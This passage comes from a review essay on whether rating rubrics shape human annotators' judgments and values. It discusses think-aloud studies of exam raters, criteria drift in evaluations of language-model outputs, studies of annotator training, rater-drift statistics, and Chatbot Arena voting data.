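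But the evidence is fairly weak. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 per group. The researchers also counted only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. If the videos affected which answers people felt sure about, this selection could have created or enlarged the difference.

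The layout of the screen can also change people's verdicts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. When both questions appeared on one screen, people labeled 26.8 percent of the tweets as hate speech. When they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language, they labeled 33.5 percent as hate speech. Models trained on labels from the different layouts also made different predictions.

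Rewording a question doesn't always have a clear effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question people answered, to try to make their choices fit a particular mathematical model of preference. The new questions had significant effects for some preference models and settings but not for others.

People also change their verdicts when the task stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. An annotator who reversed a third of their verdicts after receiving a new rubric might therefore have reversed about as many without it.

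### When the rubric is gone

None of these experiments tested whether people kept using the criteria after the instructions no longer applied. Laux and colleagues could have gathered some evidence by telling everyone after the 100 photos that the earlier instructions no longer applied, then showing them new ramps without handrails and asking whether a wheelchair user could get in alone. People who had only been following the rules should have answered like the group with the standard. People who still said no might have absorbed the rule, but they might also have reasonably concluded that a building code requires handrails because ramps are dangerous without them.

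Yang and colleagues' public data may already contain a little evidence, because the lawyers switched repeatedly between rubrics and comparisons, starting with a randomly chosen method. Someone could check whether lawyers who had just used a rubric made different choices in their first comparisons than lawyers who hadn't used one yet. Since every task had its own rubric, any difference would reflect a general habit, such as counting points, more than an attachment to particular criteria. With about 25 lawyers in each group and three comparisons from each, the test would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were larger than about 20 percentage points.

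## Do raters follow the rubric or fit it to a judgment already made?

A rater could score each criterion in turn and judge the work by those scores, or judge the work first and then look for wording in the rubric that supports the judgment. Raters who judge first seem less likely to absorb the rubric's idea of quality, because they are relying on their own. Most of the evidence on how raters decide comes from people who mark exam essays.

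### Asking raters to think aloud

In a think-aloud study, raters say what they are thinking as they read and score. The researchers record them, divide the transcript into short units, and label each one, for example as a comment on grammar or a decision about a score. The transcripts can include doubts and changes of mind that the scores don't show.

But speaking while scoring may change the rating. Someone who has to talk may read more slowly, consult the rubric more often, or settle on the score that is easiest to defend. In Wilson and Schooler's experiments, people who analyzed their reasons made different judgments from people who didn't. Raters also may not know why a text impressed them. To find out how much speaking changes scores, a researcher could have the same raters score similar texts silently and aloud, in random order, and compare the results.

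Raters who know a researcher is listening have a reason to sound as if they are following the rubric. Their departures from it are therefore more convincing evidence of how they judge than their references to it.

### Four raters of an immigration test

*Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* (Lumley, 2002) studied raters of an English test that the Australian government used in deciding whether asylum seekers could stay permanently. About 7,700 people took the test when it began in 1994. Each person wrote two short texts, and raters scored each text from 0 to 5 in four categories: task fulfillment, presentation, cohesion and organization, and grammar.

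Lumley chose four of the 65 accredited raters. They had all taught English as a second language for at least ten years, rated this test for at least two, and given consistently reliable scores. Each thought aloud while scoring the same 24 texts.

At first sight, the raters followed the scale closely. They usually read a text through, scored the four categories in turn, and sometimes reconsidered the scores at the end. Of the 3,747 comments they made while scoring, 89 percent concerned features the scale explicitly included.

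The raters had more trouble when a text didn't fit the scale. One task asked people to describe the house they would like to win in a competition, but two candidates explained why they deserved to win it. One rater gave both texts 1 for task fulfillment because they didn't answer the question. Another gave them 2 and 3, apparently because the second was longer. A third didn't comment on relevance, and the fourth objected only to the second text. The raters disagreed even though their training and written guidelines had covered relevance and encouraged them to be tolerant.

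A different text was very short but quite good. The rater kept finding that it matched the description of a 4 but feeling that it couldn't be one. The scale had no category for length or number of ideas. She considered marking it down for task fulfillment, then for cohesion, and eventually lowered its presentation score from 4 to 3 because of a couple of spelling mistakes.

Lumley concludes that raters form a complex impression of a text and use the scale's wording largely to justify their scores. If so, the 89 percent figure is evidence of how raters explain their scores, not of how they arrive at them.

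However, one of the house texts is evidence in the other direction. The rater who gave it a 1 said the score seemed harsh and should probably be a 2, but she kept it because she thought the text met the scale's description of a 1, "entirely inappropriate." She followed the wording against her own judgment, and still held that judgment afterwards. This is compliance, and is no better evidence of internalization than the spelling mistakes are.

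The scale also affected what the raters looked for. Because they had to score cohesion, three of them commented on missing linking words, which the scale didn't specifically mention. One said a writer's ideas flowed well but he should have joined his sentences. Lumley suggests that raters looked for linking words because they needed something explicit to point to. Annotators who have to justify their scores may favor headings for the same reason.

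These problems are probably less common in everyday rating. Lumley chose texts by candidates whose earlier scores had been statistically surprising, because those texts were likely to make the raters talk about difficulties.

### The halo effect

An overall impression can also influence the score for each criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect. The rater who objected to only one of the house texts gave it 2 in all four categories, including grammar, even though a text can miss the point and still be grammatical. This may be an example of the halo effect, but the text may also have deserved a 2 in every category.

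The halo effect could let annotators reward qualities that the rubric leaves out. In the earlier example, answer A beats the more insightful answer B by 4.2 to 3.6. Suppose an annotator is so impressed by B's insight that they give it 5 instead of 4 for both accuracy and clarity. This adds 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to B's total, so B wins by 4.4 to 4.2. From the scores, the company would think B was more accurate and clearer than A, and it couldn't tell that insight had decided the result.

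Similar scores across criteria don't prove a halo effect, because careful writers tend to be both accurate and clear. A better test would be to remove the headings from an answer, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether its accuracy score falls. If it fell, the annotator's preference for tidy formatting would be affecting the total score more than the rubric's designers intended. That preference might be the annotator's own or come from months of using a rubric that rewards formatting.

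### Raters who agree with one another

In *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, Wolfe (2005) compared raters who agreed closely with their colleagues to raters who agreed less. Sixty people had a week to give each of about 6,500 stories by tenth-graders a single score on a six-point scale. After two days, Wolfe measured how much each person agreed with the others and picked 12 people at random from each of the top, middle and bottom thirds. Average agreement in the three groups was 0.87, 0.80 and 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. All 36 people then thought aloud while scoring the same 24 stories.

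| | High agreement | Middle | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of decisions made before finishing a story | 0.4 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Share of evaluative comments made after reading but before scoring | 57% | 34% | 33% |
| Share of evaluative comments using the rubric's vocabulary | 47% | 34% | 34% |

Wolfe takes the high-agreement raters' greater use of the rubric's vocabulary as a sign that they had internalized the rubric. But Lumley's raters also used the scale's language while they struggled to make it fit, and even Wolfe's high-agreement raters used their own words for 53 percent of their comments. They had used the rubric for only a few days, and nobody tested what they thought of stories after the project. Wolfe expects a rater's picture of good writing to change from one project to the next as the rubric changes, which sounds more like compliance than a lasting change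 in values.

The high-agreement raters usually read the whole story before judging it, so their scores may have matched because their overall impressions did. Only about 10 percent of their evaluative comments came after they had announced a score, but they could have decided silently before commenting and then used the comments to justify the decision.

According to DeRemer (1998), in *Writing Assessment*, Wolfe and a colleague concluded in an earlier study that better raters stopped to comment more often while reading, but a later study didn't replicate this.

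DeRemer followed three highly experienced raters through 360 scoring decisions and identified three ways of working. Sometimes they searched the rubric for wording that matched their response to the text. Sometimes they gave a score from a quick general impression. And sometimes they analyzed the criterion before choosing a score, without considering alternatives. The raters differed in their methods, even on the same texts.

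DeRemer argues that this challenges a standard assumption of rater training, that raters internalize the rubric and then match it directly to the text. "Internalize" here mostly means knowing a rubric well enough to score quickly without consulting it, which a rater can do while still disagreeing with it. A quick impression could mean that the rater is ignoring the rubric, or that they know it so well that they no longer need to think about it.

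### Criteria that change during grading

People who evaluate AI outputs often write their own criteria and then change them as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. The study followed nine people who build products with language models. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out up to three well-known entities, such as brands, from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, many suggested by GPT-4, and grade outputs as good or bad.

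Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule against hashtags after some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

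Shankar and colleagues report that several participants realized they needed to go back and change earlier grades. But one participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, even though no employer was checking.

Criteria drift is evidence that people revise written criteria to fit what they see. The participants could do this because the criteria were their own. Annotators can't rewrite an employer's rubric, but they can change how they interpret a phrase such as "appropriately warm." Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would ever fully settle, though 40 minutes is too short to test this.

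*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examined these changes more systematically. Five dietitians, five math teachers, ten people who had used services like theirs and five language models wrote criteria for answers to three prompts in their field. They did so once after reading only the prompt and again after reading three AI answers to it.

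The experts often added criteria because an answer was wrong or incomplete. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The language models rarely did this and mostly based their new criteria on what the answers already contained. A rubric that a model writes after reading outputs could therefore reward features the outputs already have.

The experts also began asking for features they had just seen in the answers. The dietitians listed no criteria for visual formatting before reading the answers and an average of 1.4 each afterwards, and the math teachers went from none to 1.8. One dietitian wanted a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. The people without professional training had asked for good formatting from the start.

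Nobody had given these experts a rubric that rewarded formatting, so reading AI answers may have been enough to make them ask for formatting. Similarly, an annotator who comes to prefer tidy answers after six months might have picked up that preference from the answers rather than the rubric. The experiment proposed earlier would control for this.

The study doesn't establish that the experts' values changed. They may have wanted clear formatting all along and thought to mention it only when they saw it. The researchers also asked everyone to refine or add criteria, and had no comparison group that wrote a second list without seeing answers. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people who saw the same answers moved in similar directions because they were updating their beliefs in response to new evidence.

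### Criteria that a group negotiates

Companies often have several people write a rubric together. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had helped teams evaluate language models. They found that one person or group usually had the final say. One interviewee described colleagues who kept only the criteria they thought a model could judge correctly. So the finished rubric may omit things its contributors care about.

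The researchers then watched four university teaching experts write criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors. The experts worked alone for ten minutes and together for thirty. They agreed on a shared vocabulary and combined their lists, but had trouble finding words for what they meant and deciding how specific to be. One of them estimated that they had produced seven criteria together and that each might have produced two or three alone.

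Each expert probably ended up endorsing several criteria that they wouldn't have listed themselves. They may have learned from the others, or they may have compromised to be polite. To find out which, Chiang and colleagues would have had to ask each expert privately which criteria they agreed with. The experts rarely disagreed, but they shared a profession and much the same outlook. One said they would object to a criterion that was "deeply against my own pedagogical philosophy," and no proposal seems to have gone that far.

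When a group chooses a rubric's wording as a compromise, annotators have to work out what the group meant and have plenty of room to rely on their own judgment. Lumley similarly describes rating scales as negotiated principles that let people score reliably, but doubts that they are valid descriptions of writing.

### Where the first impression comes from

The rater who used spelling mistakes to lower a score seems to have fit the rubric to her own judgment. If raters generally do this, a rubric may affect how they explain their scores much more than what they care about.

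But an experienced rater's first impression may itself come from earlier rubrics. The Australian test borrowed its scale from an older test that Lumley's raters had worked on. When the rater felt that the short text wasn't a 4, she was relying on a sense of what a 4 is that she must have acquired by rating. Her objection to the text's length is harder to trace to the scale, which had no category for length. She may have learned to expect longer texts from teaching, from another test, or from the task itself, which set a minimum word count.

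Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The annotators in *RubricBench* changed many of their verdicts when the rubric changed, so they weren't just fitting it to their own opinions. But their rubrics contained fairly specific checks, while the Australian scale used phrases such as "generally effective." Precise criteria probably leave annotators less room to fit a rubric to their own opinions.

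On the other hand, if shared rubrics had thoroughly trained the Australian raters' impressions, we might expect the raters to have reacted more similarly to the house texts, since they had similar backgrounds and years of practice with the same scale. But the scale gave little guidance on texts like these. On an ordinary text, where the scale and the rater's impression agree, we can't tell from a transcript which came first.

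Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by adapting the experiment proposed earlier. They would randomly assign new raters to one of two rubrics, identical except that one rewards tidy formatting and the other insight. After several weeks, all the raters would choose quickly between pairs of unfamiliar answers with no rubric on the screen. The two groups should choose differently if rubrics train first impressions, but alike if raters' own judgment governs how they use a rubric, even though the scores they gave in their paid work differ.

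Comparing two opposed rubrics would also require fewer people than comparing a rubric with holistic rating. If each rubric shifted people's choices by the 5 percentage points assumed earlier, but in opposite directions, the groups would differ by 10 points. The researchers would need about 29 people per group instead of 115, before allowing for dropouts.

They should use choices between pairs instead of scores, because a rater can become stricter about everything without changing which answers they prefer.

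The researchers could then swap the two rubrics. If raters were only complying with the first rubric, they should adjust their paid scores as soon as they understand the second, and their quick choices should stay as they were before the job. If the first rubric trained their impressions, their quick choices should keep favoring the kind of answer it rewarded for a while, even as they learn to score by the second.

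## Does working with guidelines change what raters notice or believe afterwards?

Nobody seems to have trained raters on opposing rubrics and then tested their preferences. In two studies, researchers taught people to apply written criteria and tested them again weeks later. The participants noticed different things afterwards and may have changed some beliefs about what matters, but neither study tested their preferences. In interviews, people who do data work for a living mostly describe following instructions whether or not they agree with them.

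### Learning to recognize manipulation

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people labeled AI-written conversations in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. For each conversation, they chose from a list of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery. They also described in their own words what the speaker intended, how the teenager reacted, and what might happen if the teenager gave in.

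Every annotator labeled 30 conversations in the first week, 174 or 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. When annotators had labeled a conversation with a technique the first time, they used the same label again 65 percent of the time, averaged across techniques. They were more consistent about flattery (about 75 percent) than about Liking, a vaguer technique (41 percent).

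Some of this is surely ordinary inconsistency. The people who judged the same AI responses twice, three days apart and with no training in between, repeated only 68 percent of their choices. But random inconsistency should add labels to a technique about as often as it removes them.

The annotators applied about 1,820 labels in each round, an average of 91 per technique. Between rounds, the count for a technique called Labeling rose by 46 percent and the count for Liking fell by 25 percent. If a third of the labels for a technique with 91 labels disappeared at random and about as many new ones appeared, its total would typically change by about 8, or 9 percent. Rarer techniques would vary more, and a few annotators could account for much of the change, but shifts this large suggest people had learned to distinguish the techniques differently.

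The researchers think the annotators were replacing broad impressions with more precise categories. For example, annotators changed Gratitude to Give to Take 10 times and Liking to Labeling 15 times. However, the three most common replacements account for only 36 of the several hundred labels that changed.

It's harder to say whether the annotators got better at the task, because the researchers had no correct answers to check the labels against. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance. Among the experts it rose from 0.383 to 0.405, and among everyone else it hardly changed.

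AI models that learned from the later labels were slightly better at identifying the techniques. With 30 examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones, on a measure of overlap with the annotators' labels. But the researchers tested the models on conversations that the same annotators had labeled in the middle two weeks. The later labels may have been more useful only because the annotators had settled into consistent habits by then, whether good or bad.

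The annotators thought they had improved. They rated their own competence higher (Cohen's d = 0.567) and were more confident (d = 0.388). The researchers call the competence effect large, but it is medium by the usual convention. The annotators also worked faster the second time, averaging 5.9 minutes per conversation instead of 6.6, though they had seen these conversations before. Yet they found the work more demanding, and their overall workload score rose by 19 percent.

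The researchers then interviewed five annotators, one from each group. All five said they could now explain manipulation better to other people, and some had discussed the techniques with their children or peers. Annotators also described noticing manipulation in everyday life, though the researchers don't report how many did. This is modest evidence that the effect carried over beyond the task, because they weren't being paid to look for manipulation there.

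But a parent who now recognizes a show of disappointment as pressure may have always disliked that kind of pressure. It would be a deeper change if the parent came to disapprove of persuasion that once seemed harmless. The interviews contain a hint of this. People described reinterpreting irony as manipulation and looking for hidden intent in remarks they had first considered neutral.

The raters may have been right about those remarks, or they may have started to see manipulation where there was none. They weren't finding more of it overall, since the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 in the first round to 1,816 in the second.

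We also can't tell how much of the change came from the labeling, because the study had no comparison group that read the conversations without guidelines, or that learned the definitions but labeled nothing. Everyone attended training on social influence before starting. After the first 30 conversations, they attended a calibration session where they could ask questions but didn't discuss any particular text. At the end, the researchers asked annotators, "What did you learn by taking part in the study?", which implies that they had learned something.

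### Did their descriptions become narrower?

The annotators' written descriptions became broader more often than narrower, the opposite of what we would expect if guidelines narrowed people's attention. Depending on whether the descriptions concerned intentions, reactions or consequences, 40 to 47 percent covered more perspectives in the second round, while 21 to 28 percent covered fewer. An AI model sorted the descriptions without being told which round they came from, and experts checked its work.

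The experts accounted for most of the increase in the number of points people made. They listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per conversation in the second round, up from 2.28, while the others went from 2.45 to 2.51. Annotators also became more cautious in describing consequences. They moved toward calling an outcome possible instead of certain in 335 cases, and the other way in 74.

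This is evidence that guidelines don't always make people notice less. But the labeling form, unlike a rubric with three scored lines, had open boxes for intentions, reactions and consequences, which encouraged people to look for more of them.

### What comes first on the rubric

Ballard (2017), in *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition*, used an actual scoring rubric and tested people again after five weeks. The 31 participants were students who had never rated essays. Their rubric had five categories, each worth 20 points: content, organization, vocabulary, language use, and mechanics (including spelling and punctuation).

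One group learned the categories in that order, from left to right, and the other learned them in reverse. Everyone trained for about three hours and, on another day, scored the same 20 essays while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the rubric. Five weeks later, the groups switched versions, trained again and rescored the essays.

The order of the rubric's categories affected how much attention raters paid to a category. One group looked at the mechanics category for an average of 6.5 seconds per essay when it came first and 3.2 seconds when it came last. The other group, which used the two versions of the rubric in the opposite order, looked at it for 6.7 seconds when it came first and 4.8 seconds when it came last. Because both groups looked at mechanics longer when it came first, practice can't explain the whole difference.

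How much people's reading time changed between versions depended strongly on the category (partial eta squared was 0.278, meaning the category accounted for about 28 percent of the variation left after allowing for other factors). But when Ballard tested each category separately, only the first group's drop for mechanics was statistically significant. The eye-tracking analysis included only 26 people.

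Order also had some effect on memory. Before the second training session, Ballard gave people a blank rubric and asked them to fill in what they remembered. Those who had learned content first recalled 33 percent of its descriptions, while those who had learned it last recalled 15 percent. The two groups' pattern of recall across the categories differed significantly (p = 0.020, partial eta squared = 0.122), but they clearly differed only on content. The gap disappeared once everyone had trained on both versions.

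Ballard also concludes that position affected people's beliefs about which criteria matter, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Participants rated the importance of the criteria from 1 to 10 at eight points in the study. The two groups' ratings of the categories didn't differ significantly (p = 0.216, partial eta squared = 0.058).

Ballard relies instead on comparisons within each group. After five weeks, people who had learned mechanics last rated it significantly below organization, while people who had learned it first didn't. But a result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups hardly differ. People who had learned mechanics first now rated it 7.7, and those who had learned it last rated it 6.9. The gap of 0.8 was slightly smaller than the gap of 1.0 before anyone had seen a rubric, when the ratings were 7.5 and 6.5.

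Ballard's averages are more relevant here, although Ballard didn't test the change in them. Across both groups and all five categories, the average rating of the criteria's importance rose from 7.1 before training to 8.1 just after it. It was still 7.9 five weeks later, when people had forgotten much of the wording.

This may be a lasting change in belief, but there was no untrained group to compare the participants with. They may have understood the questions better after training, or given the answers they thought Ballard wanted, since Ballard had trained them.

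Annotators who come to rate every criterion as more important may still reach the same verdicts. If an annotator cares only about accuracy, clarity and format, and starts to care twice as much about each, they will still prefer the same answers. But if they also care about qualities missing from the rubric, such as insight, and care no more about those than before, those qualities will matter less relative to the rest. Ballard asked only about criteria on the rubric, so we can't tell whether this happened.

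Raters didn't fully adopt the rubric's weights for the criteria it listed. The rubric gave all five categories the same number of points, but after five weeks both groups still rated organization highest and mechanics lowest. Ballard suggests they may have learned to value organization in college writing courses, or while rating the essays.

The version people learned first may also have affected their later scores. When using the standard version, people who had started with mechanics listed first scored mechanics more severely than people who had only seen it listed last. However, the more severe group was in its second round of scoring, so experience could explain the difference.

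### What data workers say

Ballard's students earned $150 for about 12 hours and could leave afterwards. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied people with much more to lose. They analyzed 210 sets of task instructions and held 55 interviews, 41 of them with data workers, at three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of ideas, practices and objects that shapes what people take for granted.

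The Venezuelan workers earned an average of about $20 a week when, by their account, the minimum wage was about $1 a month. One woman with diabetes paid for her insulin with this income. Some instructions included a warning that anyone who gave inaccurate answers would lose access to the work, and the client decided which answers were accurate.

Workers often followed instructions they disagreed with. Gonzalo, who labeled hateful posts, said a client might not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a Latino would read it differently. He knew he would be marked wrong if he used his own judgment. This is compliance, because he could predict the client's answer without accepting it. Workers on the platforms also wrote one another guides in Spanish, partly so that their answers would match the majority's.

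Workers at the Argentine company sounded more persuaded. When unsure, most said they would follow the client because "their interpretation is usually the one that makes more sense." But their reason was that clients know what they are building and how they plan to sell it. Someone can believe this about the client's needs and still privately think a different label would be better.

Training could have a deeper effect when trainers give a good reason for it. According to a worker named Cecilia, trainers on one platform told recruits that "you have to think like a machine and not like a human." They explained that a self-driving car might cause a terrible accident if a worker labeled a police car as an ordinary one. A worker could sincerely accept that argument, which would meet Kelman's condition for internalization.

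Miceli and Posada argue that these conditions make the client's worldview seem normal and make workers obedient. Their interviews are better evidence of obedience than of a changed worldview, since some workers could explain exactly where they disagreed with the client. Obedience without a changed worldview also fits Kelman's finding that people under strong pressure change their attitudes less. However, the researchers found the platform workers through online groups where people exchange advice and warnings, and members of those groups may be more critical than other workers.

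Search quality raters do similar work. Google uses more than 10,000 of them around the world, all working from one public set of guidelines. For *The labor of search engine evaluation* (2022), researchers interviewed 21 raters and analyzed training documents to explore whether the work makes algorithms more human or humans more algorithmic. The raters' job is to supply human judgment, but they experienced it as algorithmic and described it in terms of standardization, discipline and invisibility.

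A rater who complains of working like an algorithm can probably still tell the guidelines apart from their own judgment, which sounds more like compliance than a change in values. But the interviews were about what the job is like, and a rater could resent the guidelines and still have picked up some of their ideas about what makes a good web page. To test this, researchers would have to ask raters to choose between pages for their own use.

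### Asking annotators to examine their own judgments

Instructions can also encourage people to question their judgments. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Participants first thought about how their ethnicity, gender and ability had affected their lives. After rating each text, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair and explained how their own background had shaped that view. The task took 32 minutes on average.

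Some participants reconsidered. One woman rated the job advertisement as very fair, then pointed out that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude people who spoke perfect English as a second language. She probably noticed a problem she would have objected to earlier if she had seen it, rather than acquiring a new idea of fairness in half an hour. Other participants acknowledged the limits of their perspective, including a man who said he sometimes found it difficult to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities.

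The labels people chose didn't always match what they had written. The same woman criticized the beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged her comment "gender". Arzberger and colleagues think participants sometimes fell back on familiar categories, though her comment had also mentioned the pressure beauty standards put on women. Either way, someone who saw only the tag would have missed her point about income.

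The researchers had no comparison group that reread the texts without being asked to reflect. They had written the texts to contain obvious fairness problems, so some people would probably have spotted more of them on a second reading anyway. The researchers interviewed five participants afterwards but didn't have them judge new texts. The study shows that people can notice more when they stop to think, but it doesn't show whether they keep doing so.

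### What these studies could detect

| Study | Kind of change it could detect | Retest | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Annotation Trains Annotators* | Skill, and perhaps belief | About three weeks after the first labels, during the same project | None |
| Ballard | Attention, memory and stated beliefs | Five weeks after the first training | People who learned the same criteria in reverse order |
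| Miceli and Posada | Stated beliefs, and whether people comply | None | None |
| *The labor of search engine evaluation* | How raters experience the work | None | None |
| Arzberger and colleagues | Attention, and perhaps belief | None | None |

None of these studies could detect a lasting change in preference, because nobody asked the participants to choose between pieces of work when nothing depended on the choice. Ballard came closest, since the five-week survey took place before participants trained again, but the survey recorded only what they said was important.

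Another limitation of the interviews is that people may not know when their views have changed. Gonzalo could describe his disagreement with the client because he still disagreed. A worker who had gradually come to agree with the client would have no conflict to report, and might believe they had always thought that way. Even when the annotators who labeled conversations about manipulation noticed changes between their first and second rounds, they couldn't fully explain some of them.

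The disagreements that workers remember also tend to involve things they feel strongly about. Gonzalo's own experience kept reminding him why he rejected the client's definition of hate speech. Few annotators have such a personal reason to reject the idea that a good answer uses headings. If a rubric does change people's standards, it may do so mostly on small matters like this, which they would be unlikely to mention in an interview.

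## Do ratings drift over time, and is the rubric the cause?

People who don't notice a change in their standards can't describe it in an interview, but it may still show in their ratings. Exam boards and technology companies keep millions of dated ratings. Researchers have searched these ratings for rater drift, a change over time in how a rater, or a pool of raters, scores work of the same quality. They have found plenty of drift in some kinds of rating and almost none in others. One of the clearest cases involves people who had no rubric, so drift alone is poor evidence that a rubric has changed anyone's values.

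### Two ways to measure drift

The most direct way to detect drift is to have the same people score the same work twice. If a rater gives an essay a 4 in January and a 3 in June, the essay can't be the reason for the change. But raters may remember the essay, and most people are inconsistent enough that two scores from one person are weak evidence of drift.

Exam boards can get around this by having many raters score the same few essays. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT*, did this for an Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students can take for college credit. A panel of experienced raters picked benchmark essays and agreed on their scores, and raters received copies during the marking. Each exam essay normally had only one rater, so without the shared essays, nobody could tell a rater who had become stricter from one who had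 received weaker essays.

The other method is to fit a statistical model that estimates how severe each rater is in each period. The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model. With a severity term that depends on time, it is

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α(t) − τ(k)

Here P(k) is the probability that a rater gives a piece of work the score k on some criterion, P(k − 1) is the probability of the next lower score, and ln is the natural logarithm. θ (theta) is the quality of the work, δ (delta) is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and τ(k) (tau) is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. α(t) (alpha) is the rater's severity in period t. If the estimates of α differ between periods, the rater has drifted.

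Suppose θ is 1 and both δ and τ(k) are 0. A rater with a severity of 0 who is choosing between two neighboring scores will give the higher one 73 percent of the time. If the rater's severity rises to 0.5, this falls to 62 percent, and if it rises to 1, to 50 percent.

*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes drift as raters unintentionally redefining their criteria or standards. That could change α, but so could a rater getting tired or becoming stricter about everything. Criteria drift, in which people revise their criteria as they grade, doesn't necessarily change α.

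For the same reason, a severity term can miss the change that matters most for annotators. Someone who starts to care more about format and less about insight may still give the same average score, just as the people who labeled conversations for manipulation switched techniques with almost no change in the total. Eckes analyzed ratings from a German-language exam and found that raters were much less consistent across criteria than across examinees. A model with a single severity for each rater averages over those differences.

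Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of severity because strictness applied equally to both answers cancels out. If a rater values the answers at r(A) and r(B) and then takes s points off each, the difference is still r(A) − r(B).

### Exam markers

Several early studies found that raters' severity was unstable. Park describes one in which severity changed significantly in two of three grading periods, and another in which trained raters' severity differed on each of seven days. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analyzed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used particular scores on the scale.

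Finding that some raters changed is weaker evidence of drift than finding a shift in the whole group. If a researcher tests 100 stable raters at the usual 5 percent threshold, about five will appear to have changed.

Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, also found that individual raters' accuracy varied significantly over time, but novices, experienced raters and team leaders all changed in much the same way. If working with a scale gradually reshaped people's judgment, we might expect novices to change the most, because the others had already worked with one for years.

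Large testing programs have found less drift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 1,329 raters of short written answers in a US English test. The program mixed in items that experts had scored, and raters gave these items 644,670 scores. Raters' scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Raters as a group became no more or less accurate over time, though individuals' accuracy varied a good deal from day to day.

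This result doesn't rule out drift in severity, because the study measured the size of each error but not its direction. A rater who starts out one point too harsh and ends up one point too lenient is off by one point both times.

An earlier study, summarized in Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), did track whether raters became more severe or more lenient over three yearly rounds of a multi-state test. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe about some traits and moderately more lenient about others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point, on tests with a range of 432 to 582 points.

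If raters become stricter on one trait and more lenient on another, the changes can cancel out in the total score, so a stable total doesn't prove that raters kept the same priorities. But raters can also become more lenient about a trait without caring less about it. Both of these studies were produced by researchers at Measurement Incorporated, a testing company that has an interest in showing that scores are stable.

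Two smaller findings come from outside schools. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners in a clinical exam scored the same filmed performances 1.3 points (about 6 percent) lower when they saw them late in the sequence rather than early. This is a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.35). In *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, practitioners who rate how well children are functioning took a test at their first certification and again one and three years later. Their total scores correlated with the correct scores at an average of 0.990 at first, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three.

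That is impressive stability, but a correlation doesn't show whether raters became stricter or more lenient overall. If someone scored every child two points higher than before, the correlation would be the same. Only 193 of the original 315 practitioners have results for the third year, and the ones who left may have been less reliable.

So these studies disagree partly because they measured different things. They also differ in how closely anyone supervised the raters. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes scoring programs that, like annotators' employers, use gold items to decide whom to retrain or dismiss. This supervision should reduce drift in the scores whether or not it affects what raters think.

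Feedback can also produce drift. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated raters' severity in five successive periods while team leaders gave them feedback about it. The raters drifted toward the average. A rater told they are unusually harsh has an obvious reason to be more lenient, and in Kelman's terms that could be simple compliance.

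### A million votes without a rubric

On the public site Chatbot Arena, anyone can write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad." The site reveals the models' names after the vote. Voters get no criteria and no pay. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models with fixed versions, so model updates could not explain any change in the verdicts.

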